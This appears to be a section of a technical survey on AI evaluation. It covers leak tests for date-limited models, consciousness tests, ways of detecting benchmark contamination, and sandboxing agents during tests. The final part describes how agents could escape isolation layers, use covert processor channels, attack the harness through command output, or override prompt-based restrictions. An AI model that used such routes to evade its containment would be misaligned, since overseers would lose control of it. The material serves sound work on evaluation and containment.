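To check whether such models' knowledge stops at their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia timelines. They measured surprise in much the same way as Levine and colleagues, then asked each model about individual events. The questions covered only the 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could describe and date correctly. Gemini also scored the answers. Under the strict rule, an answer needed the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question, while the lenient rule did not require the year.

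| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events before the cutoff, lenient | Events after the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (fine-tuned) | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (fine-tuned on 287,860 pairs) | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (fine-tuned) | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

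The low figures for later events probably understate how much leaked into the training data. TypewriterLM could give correct details for only a fifth of the events within its period, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. Dividing 0.6% by 20.3% suggests that its corpus covers about 3% of the later events. Even that estimate assumes that a leaked event is as easy to recall as one from within the period, which is unlikely if only a few stray documents mention it. The strict test also found no later knowledge in talkie, although Levine and colleagues had already found knowledge of the war and its aftermath in the model.

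The surprise scores have a similar weakness, because the rise after the cutoff can be small when a model is also poor at predicting events from its own period. TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for those after it. TimeCapsuleLLM, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1800 to 1875, showed a smaller rise, from 1.65 to 1.96, although its answers to the questions showed no leaks.

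The test was most useful for pointing to specific documents. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an early version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues identified two likely sources, a series on mineral resources that began in 1882 and the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The catalogue dated some periodicals by the year the series started, so volumes from decades after the cutoff passed the date filter.

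Researchers can run another check with Ranke-4B, a family of models from a team of economic historians. Luo and colleagues report that the models were trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. Researchers can ask several of the models the same question and see at which cutoff the answer first appears. An answer that appears at a cutoff before anyone could have known it suggests that later text leaked into the training data or that the prompt gave too much away.

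### Whether a model could rediscover relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said that a system that could do this would be AGI. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he used relativity to illustrate inventing new hypotheses, an ability he thought current systems were far from having.

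A corpus ending in 1911 would contain a good part of general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and predicted in 1911 that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. The main steps left were to treat gravity as curvature and to find the equations relating that curvature to matter. A prompt that suggested using curved geometry would give away one of the hardest steps. A better prompt would mention only a problem physicists already recognised, such as the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, though even this would reveal which of many anomalies matters.

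A good test would also require a prediction that was not in the corpus. General relativity predicts that the Sun bends starlight by twice the angle Einstein calculated in 1911. A model that derived the larger figure through valid steps would give much stronger evidence of discovery than one that only wrote about curved space.

Michael Hla has tried something less ambitious with GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes one version. Hla trained the model further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. The model received evidence about the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies, or radioactive decay, and had to explain why the physics it had learned could not account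 for it. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation. The problems it was given led to quantum and nuclear physics, so the experiment does not directly test what Hassabis proposed.

The prompts supplied the crucial observations and assumed that existing theory could not explain them. Reinforcement learning also helped by training the model on the same general kind of problem as those in the evaluation. Any reward for a good explanation reflects someone's knowledge of which explanations are good. Hla then reported results from the training step with the highest evaluation score, which tends to overstate how well a model will do on new problems.

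The training data was not strictly limited to the years before 1900 either. On the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla writes that the standard base model includes some later data, and describes a version without it. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which Hla calls the foundation for the physics reasoning models, was also trained on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck proposed in 1900 that hot bodies emit energy in fixed amounts, so the key idea for one of the test problems may have been in the training data.

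Hla's results suggest that a small model trained on similar problems can produce some acceptable explanations when someone points out the anomaly. They are not good evidence that the model would have identified the anomaly by itself, or that it found the explanation without help from later knowledge.

### Why a failure is hard to interpret

If a date-limited model fails to derive relativity, the simplest explanation may be that the model is weak. Luo and colleagues tested several such models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, about the same as random guessing. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. A model that can barely answer these questions would probably fail at relativity whether or not language models in general can make discoveries.

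Modern tests also make these models look somewhat weaker than they are. Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday activities from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and had a modern model rewrite them in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a much stronger modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

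A rough calculation shows that passing a test and failing it are not equally strong evidence about whether a model can make such a discovery. Suppose a model that can make the discovery would pass a particular test 20% of the time. A model that can't would pass only if the theory had leaked into its training data or there was a mistake in the prompt or scoring. Say the chance of a leak is 5%, and the model repeats a leaked theory half the time. If there was no leak, say a mistake lets it pass 1% of the time. This model would then pass about 3.5% of the time.

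Success would then multiply the odds that the model has the ability by 0.20/0.035, or about 6. Failure would multiply them by 0.80/0.965, or about 0.83, barely a change. Cutting the chance of a leak from 5% to 1% would raise the first figure to about 13 but hardly affect the second. Researchers need a stronger model or an easier target to learn much from a failure.

Levine and colleagues suggest targets closer to the cutoff, including a helicopter patent from 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent on photocopying. They also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Beyond that, progress will become harder because the supply of old text is finite.

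Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, proposed testing whether researchers who use a date-limited model can produce ideas that go beyond its training data. This would be closer to how scientists use AI. However, the researchers would know what happened after 1930 and could steer the model towards it, so it would be hard to tell whether the discovery came from them or the model.

### Withholding human talk of consciousness

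Philosophers have proposed the same kind of inference to find out whether an AI system is conscious. Google's earlier language model LaMDA produced statements that it was aware of its existence and sometimes felt happy or sad. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, did not find such reports compelling, because they were fragile and LaMDA had been trained on a huge amount of human writing about consciousness. He asked whether anyone could build a language model that describes features of consciousness without having been trained on any such writing.

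The philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Edwin Turner had already proposed a test along these lines, the AI Consciousness Test, in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*. They argue that people easily understand stories about swapping bodies or surviving death because they know what it is like to have experiences, and that an entity without experience would find such ideas very difficult. The test begins by asking whether the system thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self. Later questions deal with body swapping, the afterlife and philosophical problems about consciousness. At the most demanding level, the testers see whether the system comes up with such ideas by itself.

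A system that had read human discussions of consciousness could imitate them. Schneider and Turner would therefore cut the system being tested off from the internet and withhold information about the world, especially about consciousness and neuroscience, until the test was over. They treat a pass as sufficient evidence of consciousness but draw no conclusion from a failure, since an infant or an animal might be conscious and still fail.

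The first difficulty is deciding what to withhold. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe the need for an "epistemic sweet spot", where the system knows enough to understand the questions but too little to infer the expected answers. One of Schneider's sample questions asks the system whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. To answer, it has to know what survival means, and it needs words for any fear or sadness it might have. A capable system might work out the expected answer from that knowledge alone.

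A cutoff date does not help, because people wrote about souls, ghosts and the afterlife long before 1930. Filtering by subject would have to go far beyond philosophy, since almost any novel describes what it is like to be in pain or in love. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) suggests WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, as an example of training on factual text. But Wikipedia has articles on consciousness and the soul, so training on it would not remove the relevant material.

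*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes avoiding human language altogether by letting several AI agents develop their own in a simulated environment. Researchers would then look for structures that theories connect with consciousness, such as a word that seems to refer to consciousness. The proposal leaves open whether the agents experience anything. It would remove the problem of imitation, but researchers would have to work out what the agents' words mean without reading their own ideas into them.

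Post-training can also distort the answers. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), major AI developers train their models to deny having consciousness or feelings. A denial may therefore reflect this training, just as a claim to be conscious may reflect pretraining. The test would need a system whose developers had not taught it either answer.

Udell and Schwitzgebel set these practical problems aside and raise a deeper objection, which they call the audience problem. People want a test like this because they worry that a system might behave as if it were conscious without having the right internal structure. But a system might pass by linking deletion with death and death with sadness, and so answering that deletion would be sad. They point out that anyone who doubted before the test that such a mechanism could be conscious has little reason to change their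 mind afterwards, while people without this doubt did not need the test.

The objection is strong against the claim that a pass is sufficient evidence for everyone. It is weaker for someone who worries only that the system is copying human statements, since withholding those statements addresses that worry. In *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, Udell and Schwitzgebel allow for this exception but doubt that many researchers have only this worry.

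Schneider does not seem to have replied to the objection directly. In a later essay, *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, she argues that large language models are not conscious but that some other existing systems are serious contenders. She also thinks the ethical questions are too pressing to wait until experts agree on what machine consciousness would be.

Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test is still useful if researchers also examine how the system produces its answers. If the answers came from simple associations between words, that would matter to anyone who thinks consciousness requires more. A mechanism that resembled human introspection might persuade some doubters.

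## Checking what a model has already seen

Most models have no strict date limit on their training data, so anyone who wants to rule out recall has to find out what that data contains. The usual concern is contamination of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes several forms. The training data may contain a question word for word, a paraphrase of it, the document it came from, or a later discussion of the benchmark. Each can raise scores, and a check that detects one form can easily miss another.

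The available checks depend on what a person has access to. Someone who has the training corpus can search it. Someone who writes a test can plant a marker in its files before anyone trains on them. A researcher who can read the probabilities a model assigns to a text can look for signs that the model has seen it before, and anyone who can put questions to the model can compare its scores on older and newer questions.

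### Searching an open corpus

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index in advance. A suffix array, for example, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the section it searches, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

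*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses such an index to trace the answers of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the smallest products, which tend to be long and unusual. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by relevance. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

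A match shows that a passage was in the training data, but not that the model got it from there. In one example, OLMo solved a mathematics competition problem, and one line of its working appeared word for word in the post-training data. The line calculated the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which could appear in any text on probability. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

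To check a benchmark, researchers search for the questions instead of the model's answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculated

overlap = pieces that occur in the corpus / all pieces.

They called a question "dirty" if the overlap was at least 80%. In DCLM-baseline, a large public training collection, 27.7% of a sample of MMLU questions were dirty. For a sample from SQuAD, a reading test, the figure was 40.1%, but there they searched for the passages that accompany the questions. These passages come from Wikipedia, so finding one does not by itself mean that the question leaked.

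A language model then sorted the dirty entries. In DCLM-baseline, the correct answer appeared in the benchmark's own format for 82.6% of them and did not appear at all for 10.9%. In a web crawl from January 2025, the answer was missing for 30.2%. Only 1% to 3% of the dirty entries were false alarms, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated dialogue.

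A failed search is weaker evidence, because small changes can defeat exact matching. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) gives the example of an arithmetic problem about Alice's eight pens that appears in the corpus with five pens. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables made OLMoTrace much worse at finding the source of code snippets longer than 15 tokens.

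Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead, looking for training examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem, whatever their wording. They searched all of the post-training data for Olmo 3, a later model in the same family, and 1% of its pretraining data. They found equivalents for 76% of the programming-contest problems in CodeForces and for all of the short Python exercises in MBPP. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

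Many of these equivalents are hardly leaks. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers write all the time. But training on equivalents can still distort a score. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning test, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points when they mixed in only four equivalents per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. However, they had found no equivalents of MuSR puzzles in Olmo 3's actual data. It is less clear whether the model also became better at reasoning in general, because it scored close to chance on the related test they used for comparison, which makes that test a poor measure of improvement.

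Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore searches the web, assuming that a question found online is probably in at least one model's training data. This can show which questions models may have seen, but not which models trained on them.

### Planting a marker in test files

A benchmark's creator can add a marker, often called a canary string, to every file. The marker is a long random sequence that should occur nowhere else. Model developers can remove any document that contains it before training. Testers can later check whether a model has seen the marker by supplying the first part and asking for the rest. If the marker has 32 random digits in base 16 and the prompt supplies half of them, the chance of guessing the other half is 1 in 16¹⁶, or about 1 in 18 billion billion.

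A correct completion is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that the model has seen the marker. It may not have seen the questions, because the marker could also appear on a web page about the benchmark or in the code of a filter that looks for it. We learn even less from a failure, because the model may have trained on the file without memorising the marker, or on a copy that someone posted without it. A filter that relies on the marker would also miss such a copy.

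OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends strict filtering by canary strings and password protection for published test files. Neither measure helps with material that was public before someone turned it into a test.

### Guessing from a model's probabilities

Membership inference uses a model's own predictions to guess whether a text was in its training data. One widely used method, Min-K% Prob, records the probability that the model gives to each token of the text, and then averages the logarithms for the least likely fifth:

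score = (1/m) × sum of log P(token | preceding tokens) over the m least likely tokens.

A text that the model was not trained on usually contains a few words, such as names or figures, to which the model assigns a very low probability. Training on the text should raise the probability of those words and so raise the score.

Researchers often summarise how well such a score works by its AUC ("area under the curve"). Here, this is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and anything lower means it tends to give higher scores to texts from outside the training data.

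Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tested the method on 429 documents from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. The documents are short statements and longer minutes, dating from February 2000 to January 2026. To find out which ones were in the OLMo-2 models' training data, the researchers searched the pretraining corpus for 14-word passages from the documents. They used only passages that appeared in no earlier document, because the committee often repeats whole sentences.

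For the 7-billion-parameter model, Min-K% was not significantly better than chance at separating documents in the corpus from others of the same type and year (AUC 0.54). Its AUC across all documents was 0.77, but a score that reflected only a document's type or age could also do well, because the corpus contained 183 of the 189 statements up to 2022, only 69 of the 183 sets of minutes, and nothing from 2023 onwards. Min-K% did distinguish statements from minutes, with an AUC of 0.83.

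A document's age can also push the result the other way. Arunkumar and colleagues tested four ChronoGPT models, each trained only on text from before a known date. On average, the models predicted documents from after their cutoffs at least as well as earlier ones, and usually better. The documents came from a committee whose language had changed over the decades.

These results come from one narrow set of documents, and since nearly all the statements were in the corpus, the comparison within document types depends mostly on the minutes. A model may also have been trained on a document in a form that the search did not match. However, Arunkumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Duan and others that found the same problem with other models and texts. A high score is weak evidence that a model has seen a text unless the texts used for comparison are of the same kind and from the same period.

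### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

If a model does worse on questions based on material published after its knowledge cutoff, one explanation is that it saw the earlier material in training. This test requires only dated questions and the model's answers. But the later questions may simply be harder or easier:

observed change = change due to difficulty − advantage from exposure.

Suppose exposure raises a model's score on the older questions by 3 points, but the newer questions are easier, which raises its score on those by 5. The model then scores 2 points higher on questions from after the cutoff, so the test shows no sign of exposure.

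A model's stated training cutoff can also be misleading. OLMo-2's documentation gives a cutoff of December 2023, but the latest Federal Reserve document that Arunkumar and colleagues found in its training corpus was from November 2022. A test that relied on the stated cutoff would wrongly count questions about Federal Reserve documents from 2023 as ones the model might have seen.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, applied the method to research papers in mathematics and physics. They collected 20,277 papers published from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from 1,098 of these papers into 1,643 questions, each requiring several steps of reasoning. The table shows, in percentage points, how the accuracy of eight models changed after their cutoffs.

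| Model | Cutoff | Physics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | +4.9 | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | +0.4 | −5.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +2.5 | +4.1 |

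Accuracy rose by 2.19 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 16 results as independent although all the models answered the same questions. Easier questions towards the end would have raised every score, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later papers may have included more trivial results.

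Their main explanation for why accuracy did not drop after the cutoff is that o4-mini changed the material so much that the models no longer recognised it, even if they had trained on the papers. To test this, they removed key terms from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill in the blanks. Accuracy now fell after the cutoff, but only by 0.7 to 2.3 points. With about 2,000 blanks per model, chance could explain drops that small. Repeating the test with another set of papers and three other models gave clearer drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points.

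Rewording also weakened the signal elsewhere. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on the original programming problems but not on versions rewritten by o4-mini, although the same solutions still worked. On questions about news events from Wikipedia, rewording reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0 and turned GPT-4's drop of 1.0 points into a rise of 2.8.

Another experiment shows why a missing drop does not prove that a test is clean. Zhang and colleagues mixed 40 papers from OLMo-2's training data with other training documents to make a pool of 10,000, and estimated how strongly each document influenced the model's predictions. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for reasoning questions written by o4-mini. The model's answers to the reasoning questions therefore usually showed little sign that it had trained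 on the papers.

Such a result may mean that training on a paper does not help a model answer a difficult question about it, in which case the score is still a fair measure of reasoning. Or training may help, but a change in the difficulty of the questions hides the effect, so the estimate misses it. Comparing scores before and after the cutoff cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why 0.5 is the wrong baseline

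Arunkumar and colleagues also tested directly whether models had memorised economic outcomes. They named a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first official estimate of annualised US growth was above or below 2%. Here, the AUC is the probability that a model leans more towards "above" for a quarter of high growth than for one of low growth. The question contains only a date, so a model that has not memorised the outcomes might be expected to score 0.5.

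A model with no information about the answers can still score well above chance by luck. Suppose growth was high in eight of ten quarters in one period and in four of ten in another. Something about the dates makes the model rate "above" as more likely throughout the first period than the second. Of the 96 possible pairs of a high-growth and a low-growth quarter, it ranks 48 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and ties on 40. Its AUC is (48 + 20)/96, or 0.71. With the opposite bias, its AUC would have been 0.29. The questions are not independent, because good and bad quarters cluster in time, and a single bias can decide the answers to dozens of them at once.

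A better baseline is the score on the same questions of models that cannot remember the outcomes. The researchers gave each question to a ChronoGPT model whose training had ended before the year in question, and these models together scored 0.48. But the paper's headline figure for models without knowledge of the outcomes is 0.64, which the model with a 2011 cutoff scored over all 100 quarters. This figure is slightly too high because 47 of the outcomes were public before the cutoff. The model scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, whose outcomes it could not have known.

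The seven ordinary modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them did significantly better than the 0.48 baseline, which is good evidence that they remembered something about which years had strong growth. There was no clear evidence that they remembered individual quarters within a year. None of the seven did significantly better than a small ChronoGPT model with a 2024 cutoff once the researchers corrected for seven comparisons.

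A similar question, whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, did not work as a test of what a model had seen. Models from a second date-limited family, DatedGPT, scored 0.79 on 31 rate changes that could not have been in their training data. The researchers could not explain this, so they drew no conclusion even from a modern model's score of 0.95.

Knowing the exact cutoff does not solve the problem either when there are few questions. The ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.71 on outcomes it could have seen and 0.59 on later ones, as one would expect if it remembered some of the earlier outcomes. The model with a 2019 cutoff showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.51 on outcomes it could have seen and 0.70 on later ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

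### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and its solution has to pass tests that the model cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark because many tests were faulty and models had seen some of the solutions in training. Detecting these two problems requires different evidence. Faulty tests can lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while seeing solutions in training can raise them.

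To look for faulty tests, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for additional features. These faults would lower a model's score even if it had never seen the benchmark. The percentage does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the ones that o3 often failed. Still, 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so a score well above 84% would suggest that a model had guessed or already knew some of the hidden requirements.

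OpenAI looked for exposure by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the exact change to a rule for usernames. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for another task from a fragment of its description. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints from GPT-5.

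The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted a code comment word for word, but the comment was in the old code that every model receives when it attempts the task, and the repair deleted it. Quoting it therefore shows familiarity with the project, but not necessarily with the solution. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so the audit does not show how many of the 500 tasks each model had seen or how much this raised its score.

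A faulty test that requires a detail missing from the task description can reveal exposure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not mention. The model's reasoning referred to the setting's introduction around version 4.1 of the software. The name served as an accidental marker string, but such names are less reliable than real marker strings because a model can sometimes guess them. The model may also have learned the name from the software's public release notes without seeing the benchmark.

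Xu and colleagues had found only one of the 500 task descriptions in their crawl from January 2025, so a text search alone would have suggested little exposure. But they searched for the descriptions, not the repairs, and developers train on more than a single web crawl. OpenAI notes that many also train on the public code repositories the tasks came from.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It had questioned models about that benchmark and found fewer and milder signs of exposure, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

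## Isolating a running system from its host and the network

Even if a benchmark's solutions are kept out of the training data, an agent may look them up online during the test. A sandbox can prevent this and protect other computers from the agent, but how well it does so depends on where each of the agent's requests runs and which programs can block it.

### The path of a tool call

A model can only write a request to open a file. The software around it, called the harness, carries out or refuses that request. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices.

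Suppose an agent wants to list the files in a folder during a test. The test uses Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Following the example in AISI's *Sandboxing*, the call goes through six steps:

1. The harness sends the model its task and a description of each tool it may use. If none of the tools can run commands, the model can't run any.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and a folder.
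3. The harness reads the request and matches it to a tool. It can also hold the request until a person approves it.
4. The tool's own code runs in the harness's process, outside the sandbox. It passes a single command, "ls", into the sandbox.
5. Inside the sandbox, a kernel checks whether the account running the command may read the folder. If the command tried to contact another computer, the network rules would apply here too.
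6. The harness receives the output, cuts it if it is too long, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again.

Adding a sandbox to a test does not move the tools into it. A custom tool that downloads a web page in its own code uses the harness's internet connection, even if the sandbox has none. Inspect's web search tool also runs outside the sandbox.

If a command prints more than 10 megabytes, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and report no error, so the log can be incomplete without any sign of it. The output also carries text from the untrusted sandbox into the trusted harness. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* acknowledges that agents might one day use this kind of route to attack the harness.

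An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not read private files", is not a point of control. Pirch and colleagues note that such an instruction works only through the model, so later text can override it. All four of the popular personal-assistant agents they examined enforced file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text. An attacker who took over that code could probably get around the restrictions.

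### Five kinds of isolation

Programs use files, networks and devices by making system calls, which are requests to a kernel. Isolation layers differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

| Layer | What it shares with the host | Main cost | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and any files the rules leave visible | Very little | Short commands, or a coding assistant on its user's own computer |
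| Container | The kernel | A little memory | Ordinary tests in large numbers |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The host's kernel, but only through a narrow set of calls | Slower system calls and some incompatibility | Large numbers of untrusted programs |
| Lightweight virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hardware and a small program that imitates devices | Memory for every machine, and a short start-up | Untrusted jobs that each need their own kernel |
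| Full virtual machine | The hardware and a larger program that imitates devices | A complete operating system to store and start | High-risk tests, or tests that need several whole computers |

Process restrictions make the host's kernel refuse certain requests from a program. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that applies such restrictions without administrator rights and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. Agents often run commands that last only about 50 milliseconds, which is too short to justify setting up a container for each one.

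A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the host's kernel still handles its system calls. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. Containers use little memory, however. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each one used about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at its peak, so 512 of them took up only 5% of a large server's memory. For one of the models, commands in the sandbox took just 2.3% of the total running time, so a stronger isolation layer that doubled that time would make the whole run only about 2% longer.

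gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the agent and the host. It answers most system calls itself, so an attack written for the host's kernel reaches gVisor's version instead. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so users would hardly notice.

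A reimplemented kernel can also behave slightly differently from the original. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports the results of running 74,379 test cases from ten coding datasets in both ordinary containers and gVisor. At first, 86.78% passed in containers and 85.18% in gVisor. After the engineers fixed several bugs, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%.

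That near-tie is an average. gVisor was ahead by 1.5 percentage points on the SWE-Gym dataset and behind by 0.9 on Multi-SWE-RL. Some tests depend on timing, and slower system calls can make an existing fault appear more often. The sandbox is part of the environment E in the formulas for counterfactual effects, so researchers who compare two models should run both behind the same isolation layer.

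A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on hardware emulated in software. Firecracker emulates only a few devices, which leaves less code for an agent to attack. Ghosh gives its start-up time as a few hundred milliseconds at most. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon's cloud service uses Firecracker to run customers' code, and several companies that rent out sandboxes for agents also use it.

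Memory often limits how many virtual machines a host can run. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested Firecracker on hosts restricted to between 8 and 16 gigabytes. A simple scheduler completed only 20% to 70% of its attempts, and many machines ran out of memory. A scheduler that took memory back from machines waiting for the model's reply completed all of them. Tan and colleagues preferred gVisor partly because, they say, it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, while lightweight virtual machines need physical servers.

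Virtual machines on the same computer still share a processor, so the covert channels that Lampson described remain possible. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Weissman and colleagues found a processor attack that leaked data between Firecracker machines.

A full virtual machine can run almost any operating system and imitate a whole office network. It usually takes longer to start and needs more storage than a lightweight one. It also imitates more devices, which requires more code that might contain a flaw, so it is not automatically safer.

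METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, says in *Isolation Levels* that none of its stronger isolation layers can give a sandbox access to a graphics processor. An evaluator who needs one has to use an ordinary container for that part of the test. Tan and colleagues list graphics support as an advantage of gVisor, but *Steerability via constraints* (2026) calls that support experimental.

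Configuration can undo any of these layers. If the evaluator gives the agent write access to a shared host folder, the agent can change files outside the sandbox. Inspect therefore blocks such folders by default for Docker, the container software it has built-in support for.

### Choosing a level of isolation

AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025 with a protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs. The protocol separates isolation into three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the underlying machine or compromising that machine. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can contact.

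Strong isolation on one axis does not make up for weak isolation on another. A full virtual machine with unrestricted internet access protects the host but nothing else. A model that can only answer in text needs much less host isolation, because it cannot run commands.

AISI recommends stronger isolation for more capable models and higher-stakes tests, and leaves each decision to a technical lead and a senior person responsible for the risk. Its toolkit has three options for building the test environment. Docker Compose runs a few containers on one machine, Kubernetes manages many containers across several machines, and Proxmox runs full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

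METR combines these choices into two levels. At the "standard" level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's author decides what it can contact. At the "strict" level, METR's software removes special privileges, normally uses gVisor or a lightweight virtual machine, and lets only the person launching the test open network connections. If a task is incompatible with one of these controls, the software does not start it. This is sensible because otherwise an evaluator could run a test wrongly believing that a control was on.

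Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how well an already released model repairs faults in public Python projects, as in SWE-bench Verified. The model needs a command line and a text editor, but it should not have web search because it could find the published repairs. A container is probably enough if the machine holds nothing else of value. On a shared machine, gVisor would add protection with few drawbacks.

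The evaluator should install the necessary packages beforehand and then give the sandbox no network access. Even access to a package index could expose the solution, because the index includes later versions of the projects the agent is asked to fix, with the faults already repaired. The hidden tests should be in a separate container that the agent cannot reach.

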